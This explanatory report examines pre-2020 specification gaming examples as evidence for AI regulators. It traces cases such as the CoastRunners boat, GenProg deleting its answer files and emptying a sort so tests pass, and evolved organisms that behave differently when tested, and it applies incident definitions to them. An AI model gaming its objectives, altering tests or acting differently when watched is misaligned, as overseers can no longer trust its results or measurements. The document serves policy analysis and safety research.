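# Pre-2020 specification gaming examples as evidence for regulators

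## What specification gaming is and what regulators use evidence for

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective given to an AI system without achieving what its designers intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post for the AI company DeepMind, defines it in nearly those words. The standard example is a boat in a racing game that circled for points instead of finishing the race. Researchers began publishing collections of such cases in the 2010s, nearly all of them from games, simulations and laboratory experiments. The collections soon reached policy writers, and *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, retells several of the cases.

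Whether a specification gaming example can support a binding rule depends on what the regulator is trying to prove with it. This report covers examples published before 2020. Later failures, including those of language models in commercial use, are a separate body of evidence.

### How a score comes apart from its purpose

Training works by increasing a numerical score. In reinforcement learning, a system called the agent acts by trial and error, a *reward function* scores what it does, and training adjusts the agent to raise the total. An evolutionary algorithm instead keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one with a *fitness function*, copies the high scorers with small random changes, and drops the rest. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of evolving a walking robot, where an obvious fitness function is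 the distance the robot covers before it falls over.

Usually the number is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that designers use in place of the outcome they want. This substitution causes most of the problems, and a small invented example shows how.

An office-cleaning robot works a one-hour shift. At the start, 20 pieces of dirt are scattered over the floor, and each takes two minutes to find and pick up. The designers want a clean floor, but the robot can't measure how clean the floor is. It does have a counter on its suction inlet, so they write a reward function that adds one point for every piece that goes in. The robot can also empty its bin onto the floor. That dirt lands in a heap, and picking it up again takes only half a minute per piece, including the time spent tipping it out. Here are four ways the robot could spend the hour.

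| What the robot does | Score | Pieces on the floor at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Collects all 20 pieces, then stops | 20 | 0 |
| Collects all 20, then tips them out and re-collects them twice | 60 | 0 |
| Collects 10, then tips them out and re-collects them eight times | 90 | 10 |
| Collects 1, then tips it out and re-collects it 116 times | 117 | 19 |

The arithmetic is short. Collecting *k* scattered pieces takes 2*k* minutes and earns *k* points. The other 60 − 2*k* minutes go on the heap, at two points a minute. The total is *k* + 2(60 − 2*k*), which is 120 − 3*k*. So once the robot has found the trick, every extra piece of real cleaning *lowers* its score by three points, and the best available policy is to pick up one piece of dirt and spend 58 minutes dropping it and picking it up. (The second row is nasty in its own way. The floor ends up clean, and a designer who only looks in at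 the end of the shift would see nothing wrong.)

The robot doesn't need anything like intent to learn this. Early in training it acts more or less at random. If it opens the bin by accident, the counter rises faster, and the training algorithm makes bin-opening a little more likely next time. An evolutionary algorithm would produce the same result, because a candidate with a leaky bin would outscore its neighbours and leave more copies. A weak training algorithm might never discover the bin trick, and would then produce a robot that simply cleans. More generally, Krakovna and colleagues attribute the fault to the specification rather than the learning algorithm, and they expect correct specification to matter more as algorithms improve.

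The robot example is an old one. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, warn in a footnote that if you score a vacuuming agent by the dirt it cleans up, some clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. Animals also game their rewards. Rudner and Toner mention a captive dolphin in Mississippi whose handlers gave it fish for bringing them litter. It stored the litter in a corner and tore off small pieces, trading each one for a fish.

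Patching the reward function tends to replace one proxy with another, because designers use proxies when the real goal is hard to measure. Deducting a point for every piece that leaves the bin fixes the invented case, since re-collecting then earns nothing, but it doesn't stop Russell and Norvig's agent, which fetches its dirt from outside. Designers could instead drop the counter and reward the robot for an office in which it sees no mess. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot with that reward and points out that it might shut off its own vision, or cover the mess with something it can't see through. The designers want to measure how clean the floor is, which, as Russell and Norvig observe, is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt.

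Rudner and Toner describe the gap in terms that are useful outside computer science. The *ideal specification* is what the designer wants (a clean floor), the *design specification* is what the designer writes down (a point for each piece of dirt picked up), and the *revealed specification* is what the system actually does (pick up and drop the same piece of dirt for an hour).

The word "intended" makes the definition hard to apply when assessing evidence. Krakovna and colleagues concede that surprising solutions lie on a spectrum and that they have no objective way to tell the bad ones from the brilliant ones. They put Move 37 at the brilliant end. The Go program AlphaGo played it in its second game against Lee Sedol, where it startled human experts and proved pivotal. Deciding whether a behaviour counts as gaming therefore requires some record of what the designers wanted, preferably one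 made before the behaviour appeared. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, provides such a record in software. Each environment has a reward that the agent sees and a separate performance function that it does not. Two standard agents learned to maximise the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden function in the environments built to test specification. The researchers expected this because neither agent had any mechanism for handling the problem.

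*Reward hacking*, the narrower term, is specification gaming by a system trained on a reward signal, but usage in the literature is loose. Amodei and colleagues apply "reward hacking" to any objective function that a system can game, including those used in evolutionary algorithms. They treat "wireheading", in which an agent tampers with the sensor or computer that produces its reward, as one variety of it. Lehman and colleagues use the two terms as synonyms. The DeepMind post calls such tampering "reward tampering" and discusses it as a separate challenge. Anyone who quotes two of these sources together should check that they refer to the same thing.

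### The main publications, 2016 to 2020

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016 by researchers at Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI, sets out five research problems concerning accidents, meaning roughly unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Two of them, *negative side effects* and *reward hacking*, arise when designers write down the wrong objective. An example of a negative side effect is a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because its reward includes nothing about vases. *Scalable oversight* concerns objectives that are impractical to check often. For example, a robot can't ask about every object on the floor before deciding whether it is rubbish or somebody's phone. The last two problems concern the learning process. *Safe exploration* is about trying out actions while avoiding dangerous ones, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical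 socket. *Distributional shift* is about behaviour learned in one setting, such as an office, that becomes dangerous in another, such as a factory floor.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) makes a general claim and a modest one about reward hacking, and people who cite it tend to need the general one. That claim is that hacks turn up in so many domains that the problem may be deep, and that it will probably become more common as agents and environments grow more complex. The paper lists causes that the cases share, such as goals the agent can only partly observe, and measures that track success until an agent optimises them hard (Goodhart's law, in economics). The list answers the objection that each case is just one designer's incompetence and teaches nobody else anything. This matters to regulators because a general rule could address shared causes, whereas ordinary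 liability for defective products might well be enough if bad objectives are individual blunders. The modest claim is that in the relatively simple systems of 2016 these problems might not occur at all, or that developers could correct them without much harm.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, published on 21 December 2016, presents the boat race as an example of a wider habit of using "imperfect but easily measured proxies" and calls the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game. Dario Amodei is an author of both the post and the paper, so the two are hardly independent sources.

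Lehman and colleagues followed in March 2018 with a collection of anecdotes from digital evolution, a neighbouring field. They wanted mainly to show that evolution inside a computer can surprise people, and they make the link to AI safety in the discussion at the end. On 2 April 2018, Victoria Krakovna posted a master list on her personal blog that merged several existing collections and invited new entries. She is also the first author of the DeepMind post of 21 April 2020, which summarises the list, by then around 60 examples long, and sorts the examples by cause. Although that post was published after 2019, it mostly explains cases that were already in print.

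### Mechanism, risk and effect

Suppose a regulator is drafting a rule for cleaning robots and someone submits a video of one tipping out its bin. The video could be evidence for three different claims.

An example of specification gaming could be evidence of *mechanism*. It could show, for instance, that training a robot on the number of pieces of dirt it picks up can teach it to spill dirt. One well-documented run is enough to show this, and a second adds little.

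Evidence of *risk* has to show that the mechanism poses a significant danger to people. The regulator needs to know how many robots on the market learn from a count of pieces, how often they spill, and whether anybody slips. Ten reports of spilled bins would be alarming if 20 such robots existed (half of them) and close to negligible if there were 50,000 (one in 5,000). The number of systems in which the failure could have appeared is the *denominator*, and a collection of striking examples doesn't include it. Lehman and colleagues saw this gap in their own field and suggested surveying practitioners to find out how common such surprises are. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) still reported little systematic work on when or how reward hacking occurs.

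Evidence of *effect* has to show that the proposed rule would reduce the risk. The video doesn't help with this. The regulator would want to compare robots built under the rule with robots built without it. The rule might not reduce the risk, because a rule is itself a specification and can be gamed. For example, a robot that fetches its dirt from the corridor would pass a compulsory test for bin-tipping. The early literature offers ideas for reducing the risk but not much data. Amodei and colleagues list ten possible ways to address reward hacking, but they call them preliminary and add that fully solving the problem looks very difficult.

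The separation is older than AI policy. In a 1983 report on how US agencies assess health risks, the National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, divided the work into four steps: hazard identification, dose-response assessment, exposure assessment and risk characterization. Choosing a regulatory response was a further task, involving value judgements about how much risk is acceptable and what control may reasonably cost. The scheme was designed for chemicals. *Federal Risk Assessment Paradigm*, a teaching slide from the University of Texas at Austin, summarizes hazard identification as asking whether the agent, meaning a substance, causes the adverse effect. Evidence of mechanism corresponds roughly to hazard identification, evidence of risk to the other three steps, and evidence of effect to the choice of response.

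Examples from games and simulations do not fit hazard identification exactly, which weakens them as evidence. According to the National Academies' *Revision of 1983 Framework To Incorporate Ecological Risk Assessment*, hazard identification determines whether exposure can make a health condition more common. A boat going round in circles does not affect anybody's health, so a case like this can prove the mechanism beyond doubt and still fall short of the first step. However, under the 1983 text, an agency may stop after hazard identification and regulate anyway if its policy or statute provides for it. Evidence of the mechanism and a plausible route to injury could then be enough for some regulators under some laws.

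Regulators shouldn't let strong evidence for one claim make up for missing evidence for another. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) asks for separate evidence for each consequential claim and warns against averaging everything into a single risk score. Even sixty vivid cases that demonstrate a mechanism are evidence only of that mechanism. Regulators can also be too strict about this. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks.

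### Who is asking

"Policymakers" include several kinds of body that need different evidence. A research funder decides whether a problem deserves study. It needs little more than evidence of mechanism, and if it guesses wrong, it wastes a grant. *Concrete Problems* suits funders well because it proposes experiments for each problem. A standards body writes technical specifications, which firms often adopt voluntarily, so it needs a failure that two laboratories can reproduce with the same procedure. It cares less about how many people the failure has hurt than about whether anyone can write a test for it.

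A legislature decides which powers should exist. It can act on foresight or public values without proving how often injuries occur, though it would be wise to ask whether the problem ever arises outside video games. The regulator, a public body that imposes or enforces binding rules, generally has the least discretion. It works within powers that a legislature has granted, it usually has to meet a threshold set by statute, and the firms it regulates can often take it to court. It is therefore the body most likely to need evidence of mechanism, risk and effect together.

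A regulator also has to take evidence from people with a stake in the outcome. In the United States, for example, anyone may file a public comment on a proposed rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence in such comments on AI, describes an ongoing dispute over what counts as credible evidence and who gets to supply it. It also cites earlier work on how regulated firms can gain control of a decision by submitting large amounts of technically complex material. The study sorts the science that commenters cite by publication status, which varies across the specification gaming literature. The boat race example comes from a company blog post, and the master list of examples began on a personal blog. The evolution anecdotes had mostly spread by word of mouth until Lehman and colleagues collected them in a paper, which the journal *Artificial Life* published in 2020.

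## Tracing the catalogued cases to their sources and counting them

A specification gaming example usually reaches a regulator third-hand. Somebody ran an experiment, somebody else summarised it in one sentence for a list, and a consultation response quotes the list. Checking the case means tracing it back to the original report to find out who saw the behaviour, what they measured, whether it happened again and how they fixed it. That report is also the most likely place to find a record of what the designers wanted.

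Most cases have gaps in these answers. A gap limits what the case can support but doesn't disqualify it. A missing original report is more serious because it leaves nothing to check.

### Four cases with a known source

The boat race is easy to trace to its source, a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI about an agent their own company had trained. The agent played CoastRunners, one of the games OpenAI used when it started running experiments on Universe, its software for training and measuring agents. Most players take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats if possible. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim well enough and put the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

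The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Despite catching fire repeatedly, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Clark and Amodei add that circling earned more than anyone could by completing the course normally. This matters more than the 20 percent because it shows that the fault lay in the score. If a skilled racer could have beaten the agent's score, the agent would merely have been playing badly.

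The post is a first-hand account of one agent in one game. It doesn't give the number of training runs that ended in the lagoon, the number of human players or the name of the algorithm. Clark and Amodei suggest having the agent imitate human players, letting people rate its attempts, or training it on many similar games so that it picks up a common-sense idea of what racing games reward. They think a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough, but they report no test of any of these remedies on the boat. They also warn that the third could go wrong, because an agent that had played many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road never matters much.

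In 1997 Robert Feldt used digital evolution to design control software for the gear that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums. Feldt wanted the aircraft to stop quickly but smoothly, so a controller scored well if it put little stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot. He expected evolution to need many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

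Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the physics simulator. The winning controllers were braking with a force so large that the number representing it no longer fitted in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, as a mechanical odometer does after its last digit. The simulator then treated zero force as zero stress and gave a perfect score.

This first-hand account comes from Lehman and colleagues, who include Feldt, but it appeared about twenty years after the event. Anyone who plans to rely on the case should read Feldt's own 1998 paper, because the retellings are a little imprecise. Krakovna's master list, which survives in a public copy called *Specification Gaming Examples*, describes an algorithm "for landing aircraft", which sounds like an autopilot. Lehman and colleagues head their account "Floating Point Overflow", but standard floating-point arithmetic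 turns an oversized number into infinity, while integers roll over to zero. The discrepancy probably has a simple explanation, but an opposing expert could use it to attack the account at a hearing. Lehman and colleagues don't describe how Feldt repaired the simulator. They report that the episode led to ideas about using evolution to find software bugs, which later became a field of its own.

GenProg is a program that repairs other programs. The user supplies a faulty program and a set of tests, and GenProg evolves altered versions of the program, scoring each by the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests because it contains nothing out of order.

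In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, though they were still plainly broken. One of them had deleted the files of correct answers, so the test had nothing to compare outputs with and gave every program in the population a perfect score.

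Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's developers, told both stories in a talk. The master list cites Weimer (2013), *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, for both. Lehman and colleagues trace the deleted files to a 2010 paper by Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, so a careful citation for that case should use that paper.

Weimer's talk also gives the best evidence in any of the four cases that the behaviour kept happening. On "day one", he says, his team gave GenProg a small web server with five tests and one security hole in its handling of POST requests (the kind a browser sends when somebody submits a form). GenProg removed POST handling altogether. Other programs slept forever, and a check for infinite loops missed them because they used no processor time. When the team worked on PHP, a widely used programming language, two layers of test software encoded errors differently,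 so when GenProg produced a program that crashed every time, each crash registered as a pass. Weimer asked his audience to imagine this happening at a company and to say who would be responsible.

The fix was usually a better test. A sixth test for the web server produced a high-quality repair, and so did more tests for the sorting program. Weimer puts the relationship in a formula:

repair quality = min(technique, test suite)

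A better repair algorithm doesn't help once the tests are weaker than the algorithm. He also suggests checking, for every test, whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass it, which takes almost no effort.

The oldest of the four cases is Karl Sims's work from 1994. Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving the joints, and let evolution change the bodies and networks together. In one set of experiments, he scored each creature by its average ground speed over a simulated lifetime of ten seconds. He hoped they would evolve limbs or move like snakes, but they became tall and stiff and fell over. Some also somersaulted on the way down, which carried them further.

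To see why falling scored so well, suppose a creature is a rigid pole 20 metres tall that only topples. Its midpoint lands 10 metres from where it started, which over ten seconds counts as an average speed of one metre per second. A pole twice as tall scores twice as much. Evolving greater height also takes a much smaller change than evolving a working pair of legs.

Sims fixed the problem by giving each creature time to settle at the start of the simulation, before any movement counted. He too co-wrote the Lehman paper. The trick reappeared when Peter Krcah, working with a different simulator, bred creatures to jump and scored them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached. Most grew to about 15 centimetres and jumped about 7, but a few were tall towers that stood still. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started nearest the ground.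 Some creatures scored almost ten times better. Each was a long pole with a heavy head that kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air without a jump.

### The tank story

In one story, a neural network learns to spot tanks in photographs for the army. It gets every picture right, including pictures it has never seen, but fails completely in the army's own tests. Somebody then notices that the photographs with tanks were all taken on sunny days and those without tanks on cloudy days, so the network has learned to recognise the weather.

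For decades, AI teachers have told the story of a neural network that was trained to recognize tanks in photographs but learned an incidental difference between the photographs instead. The writer Gwern Branwen spent years looking for its source, and his essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* lists the versions he found by decade. They disagree on most details. The tanks are in the sunny photographs in a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, but in the cloudy ones in a 1998 version. Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer, said in 2011 that the laboratory had developed two rolls of film differently. A 2012 textbook attributes the mistake to the angle of the shadows, because the photographer took pictures of the tanks in the morning and of the empty range after lunch. In other versions, the network had to distinguish American tanks from Soviet ones, or real tanks from plywood cutouts. The versions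 that cite a source cite only another recent retelling, and the citations go no further back.

Branwen's best guess is that the story grew out of a question from Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist. In a 2013 email, Fredkin recalled that about half a century earlier he had heard a talk in Los Angeles on detecting tanks, and had suggested at the end that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He didn't claim that anybody ever checked. Branwen connects the talk with a project by Laveen Kanal and Neil Randall, whose 1964 paper on finding tanks in aerial photographs mentions no such failure. Their group's earlier studies included a processing step that removed overall brightness. On this account, people repeated Fredkin's suggestion as fact and later tellers invented the rest, but no known document proves this.

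The original report may be secret. Kanal wrote in 1991 that his method worked well enough for the army agency behind the project to classify the final reports. O'Connor (2022), working from declassified CIA documents, found a secret programme that ran from 1963 to 1966 and tried to turn an early neural network, the Mark I Perceptron, into a tool for photo interpreters. Because some work of this kind was secret, the lack of a published source is weaker evidence against the story than it would be for university research. But this makes only the story's setting believable, and there is still no record of the failure itself.

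Retelling has also changed the story's status. As Jeff Kaufman observes in *Detecting Tanks*, one Dreyfus paper introduces it as a "legend" and gives no source. Hubert Dreyfus's book of the same year has nearly the same passage without that word. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, has an entry titled "Image Classification of Battle Tanks". A report attached to that entry is Branwen's essay, which concludes that the event probably never happened.

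Retelling can also distort a real experiment. Branwen describes a 2017 article about a network that learned to tell wolves from dogs by looking for snow in the background. The researchers had trained the network badly on purpose to see whether people could spot the flaw, but the article presented the flaw as an accident.

The lesson of the tank story is correct, since networks do pick up irrelevant patterns in their training data, but the story is so plausible that people feel little need to check it. They also seem to have added details as they passed it on, such as the figure of exactly 200 photographs in several versions. A regulator who cites the story in support of a rule gives opponents an easy objection, and doesn't need to, since Lehman and colleagues describe a real experiment with much the same lesson. Researchers evolved networks to tell food from poison, but always presented the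 two alternately, so the networks learned nothing about either and just reversed the last correct answer. Shuffling the order solved the problem. The master list includes this experiment but not the tank story.

### How researchers compiled the two collections

Lehman and colleagues asked digital evolution mailing lists for anecdotes and received 90 submissions. They chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection and made everyone behind those submissions a co-author. They describe the accounts as first-hand and fact-checked but don't explain how they checked them. First-hand testimony is still much better than the tank story because there is a named person to ask.

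The paper sorts its 32 anecdotes into four groups: fitness functions that rewarded the wrong thing, bugs that evolution exposed, legitimate solutions that were better than anyone expected, and parallels with biology. Only the first two groups concern specification gaming, and they contain 11 of the paper's 27 titled stories. The other two groups include an evolved table that has stayed in use for nearly two decades and a computer-generated picture that won an award at a student art show. It is therefore inaccurate to cite the paper for "32 cases of AI gaming its objective."

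Krakovna compiled her list by merging earlier ones, which her announcement, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, credits to Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others. Readers submit new cases through an online form. She includes a case only if the behaviour is clearly a hack rather than just a poor solution.

Krakovna later wrote that the list had 30 examples when she posted it and that people had since submitted 20 more through its form. She estimated that she had spent about 10 hours on it in total, and she credited other people with finding and summarising the examples. She standardised the format, tidied the summaries and decided whether each example fitted the definition. Ten hours for 50 examples averages 12 minutes each, which is enough to apply a definition but far too little to trace a case to its source, so whoever cites the list has to do the tracing.

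She used the list for outreach and research, and didn't build it as a statistical sample. She thought it had spread partly because it is fun to read. She had noticed that people who hear a single example tend to reply that the designer could just close that loophole. Fifty examples make that reply less convincing, because each loophole looks obvious only afterwards. This is a reasonable argument that objectives are hard to write, and it doesn't require any claim about how often gaming happens.

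On the research side, the examples helped her separate two kinds of fault. The first is choosing the wrong score, as the boat's designers did. The second is implementing the score badly, as in the Atari game Q\*bert, where an agent found a bug that made the platforms blink and produced a flood of points. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy. Sims's falling creatures and GenProg's empty list are examples of the first kind and needed a better measure. Feldt's aircraft is an example of the second, because low stress was a sensible thing to ask for but the simulator miscalculated it.

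### What the master list contains

The public copy of the master list has 62 entries. The table below classifies 61 of them and leaves out one that cites a 2021 paper. Each entry's setting and consequence come from the list's short description of it. Each entry counts once, under the more specific setting if it fits two. The copy has no date but must be from 2021 or later, and the count is from October 2026.

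| Setting | Entries | No effect described outside the experiment | Crashed other software or deleted files | Affected outside players of a game | Injury, or loss of money or property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game (video, board or tabletop) | 26 | 23 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Simulated body, organism or physical system | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Software or data task | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Physical robot or circuit | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
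| Product in public use | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 61 | 56 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Some of these decisions could have gone the other way. Five entries describe a robot or a robot arm without mentioning whether it was real, and the table counts all five as simulations. Moving them would raise the physical row from four to nine and leave the last column at zero. The four entries in the physical row now are a Lego robot that reversed along a straight stretch of track when it should have followed a curve, two evolved electronic circuits, and a Roomba vacuum cleaner. The Roomba's owner had connected it to a neural network of his own that rewarded speed and penalised hits on the bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it has no bumpers on the back. Roombas are a commercial product, but this behaviour came from one person's experiment. (His tweet has no year in the list. Its identification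 number, which encodes the time of posting, puts it in November 2018.)

The list's only pre-2020 product in public use is the video game Elite Dangerous. In 2016 its computer-controlled ships started attacking players with weapons far more powerful than the designers had intended, but it's doubtful that this was specification gaming. According to an explanation quoted in the list, a networking fault let the ships merge the properties of different weapons. The list's description doesn't mention any objective that the weapons helped to satisfy.

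The other case that affected outside players is Eurisko, a program that won a tabletop war-game tournament two years in a row in the early 1980s. It exploited the rules, for example by spending its budget on a huge number of stationary, defenceless ships. The human entrants' loss appears to be as serious as any harm in the list.

The zero counts are based on one-line summaries, which can leave things out. For example, Weimer mentions that some of GenProg's programs sent developers so many emails that Amazon, whose computers the team was renting, warned the team that it looked like a spammer. The list has no entry for this small effect on outsiders. A regulator who needs to know about consequences has to read the original reports.

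Those reports range from papers in *Nature* and *PLOS Computational Biology* to a comment on the forum Hacker News, which is the source for an image classifier that worked out its answers from the timing of a hard drive. The source for several other entries is a YouTube video. The entry on an agent that made a key reappear in the game Montezuma's Revenge includes a caveat that this may be an intentional feature of the game.

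The 61 entries cite 51 original sources, and three entries come from Sims's paper alone, so the entries are not 61 separate experiments. At least 14 entries came to the list through the Lehman collection, so adding the two collections together would count those cases twice.

### Why the lists yield no rate

The master list doesn't include the total number of experiments from which its cases were drawn, and the plausible range for that total is wide. Sixty genuine cases would be 10 percent of 600 experiments but 0.01 percent of 600,000.

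The count of 60 is also uncertain. Lehman and colleagues explain that academic papers usually present the final, successful experiments as if they were the only ones. If researchers publish one gaming case in ten, then 60 published cases represent 600 real ones, and the lower figure rises to 0.1 percent. If they publish one in a hundred, it rises to 1 percent. Selection therefore distorts the picture in both directions. The lists overrepresent striking failures relative to uneventful experiments, but they also omit many failures that researchers fixed and never wrote up.

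It is also unclear what to count. In the story of the deleted files, one of the programs that GenProg evolved deleted them. That is a rare event among all the programs it evolved, but it ruined the only experiment, so counting by experiment gives a rate of one in one. A regulator who asks how often systems game their objectives would have to say whether "systems" means training runs, finished products or hours of operation, and the answers could differ by several orders of magnitude.

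The length of the list can't show a trend either. The list doubled in the two years before Krakovna and colleagues summarised it, but according to a comment on another copy of *Specification gaming examples in AI*, recent attention had brought in a number of new submissions. The length therefore depends partly on how many people have heard of the submission form. Of the 61 entries in the table, 26 cite sources from 2018 or 2019, a pattern that more gaming, more reinforcement learning research or more publicity would each produce.

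Lehman and colleagues conclude that the diversity and abundance of their anecdotes suggest that surprise is common in digital evolution. This deserves some weight as the professional judgement of more than 50 researchers, but the collection itself is weak evidence for it, because a call for surprising stories brings them in whether surprises are common or rare. The claim also covers surprises of every kind, including pleasant ones.

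Weimer's comparison of repair tools comes close to supplying a denominator, listing GenProg with 105 bugs, about 10,000 tests and five million lines of code. If he had also recorded how many of GenProg's repairs gamed the tests, his figures would give a rate of gaming for one tool in one period. Controlled studies that fix the number of runs in advance came later.

### What a selected list can prove

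Selective listing doesn't weaken the evidence that a mechanism exists, since one well-documented run is enough to show that. A list can also show that the same trick turns up under different methods, which is harder to dismiss as one programmer's mistake. Sims's creatures learned to fall in 1994, under an evolutionary algorithm. In 2018 David Ha let a reinforcement learning agent alter its own body, and it developed extremely long legs that let it reach the goal by falling forward. The boat example also has a predecessor. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for progress towards a goal and didn't penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles around the goal, earning reward on the approaching part of each lap.

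Programs in two separate projects evolved to cause crashes. In a class at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997, students' programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One evolved player began requesting moves very far away. The opposing programs expanded their model of the board to include the new square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. About ten years later, a team bred AI players for a strategy game, with losers more likely to die out, and several players developed ways to crash the game.

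Carelessness doesn't explain every case. Lehman and colleagues describe how William Punch helped a group of physicists search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using an energy model that the physicists had vetted well. The evolutionary search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model, but the next results broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. A sceptic could still fairly object that the researchers in these cases were working with toys. The table already has 51 games and simulations in it, and adding 50 more wouldn't answer that objection.

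The lists also contain useful evidence about attempted fixes. Charles Ofria, who was studying digital organisms (small programs that copy themselves), wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. After every mutation he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to climb again. Ofria found that he had used the same inputs in every test, and that some organisms had evolved to stop copying whenever those inputs appeared, which let them pass the test while copying quickly everywhere else.

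Ofria changed the test inputs to match the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates kept rising. Certain tasks sped up an organism's copying, and some organisms now performed them only part of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and afterwards it could still copy faster than its rivals. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and deleting any organism that was about to outpace its ancestors. His first two attempts had seemed reasonable, so a developer's assurance that it has closed a loophole is much weaker evidence than a measurement made after the fix.

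## Deciding whether a case was a harm, a hazard or neither

An official who cites a specification gaming case as a "harm" or an "incident" is making a claim that an opponent can check against a published definition. Four definitions are worth checking, and their criteria differ. Only one existed before 2020, so anyone who applies the other three to pre-2020 cases is judging those cases in hindsight.

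### The four definitions

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) gives the oldest definition, which is of an "accident". An accident happens when a designer has an objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system "designed and deployed for that task" produces harmful and unexpected results. Under this definition, reward hacking can cause an accident but is not itself one.

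The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". The database's current editorial rules, in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), count only harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. A system is implicated if the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without it.

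A case counts as "near harm" only if the system helped to start a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, and something outside the system stopped it. If a robot starts moving dangerously and a worker cuts the power, that is near harm, but it usually isn't if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. The database has a second category, "issue", for alleged harms that have yet to occur or be detected.

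The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) separates actual from potential harm. It defines an *AI incident* as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm: injury or damage to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting certain basic rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. An *AI hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to one of these harms.

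Under the OECD's definition, an incident can involve harm of any severity and can happen before release. Perset and Aranda give the example of a developer who infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material. They count financial loss as harm to property. They classify near misses as hazards, whereas the AI Incident Database classifies near harms as incidents, so the same event can be a hazard in one scheme and an incident in the other.

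The EU AI Act of June 2024 uses the term *serious incident*. An AI system must malfunction or have an incident, and one of four results must follow from this, whether directly or indirectly:

- death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

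The EU AI Act doesn't define "incident" on its own. In its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the European Commission interprets "malfunction" broadly, as any function that doesn't perform as intended, and gives "unexpected system behaviour" as an example. Specification gaming meets that part of the test almost by definition, so whether a case counts depends on whether it led to one of the listed results. *Article 73* of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems placed on the EU market to report such incidents. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the rules for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

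### Three cases under each definition

The table applies the definitions to OpenAI's boat, Feldt's aircraft arrestor and the answer files that one of GenProg's evolved programs deleted. Each cell gives the deciding element.

| Definition | Boat race | Aircraft arrestor | GenProg's deleted files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident, from Amodei and colleagues | No: unexpected, but not harmful | No: nobody deployed the controller | Probably not: a real loss, but in an experiment rather than a deployed system |
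| Incident, under the rules of Atherton and McGregor | No: the failure stayed inside testing | No: no chain of events towards a real injury | Doubtful: property lost, but perhaps too little to count |
| AI incident, from Perset and Aranda | No: no harm on the list | No: no harm on the list | Arguably yes: harm to property, with no minimum severity |
| AI hazard, from Perset and Aranda | No: this agent had no plausible route to a listed harm | Possibly: depends on whether anyone might have installed the controller | Yes: the same behaviour could plausibly have destroyed files that mattered |
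| Serious incident, in the EU AI Act | No: none of the four results | No: none of the four results | No: the harm to property was not serious |

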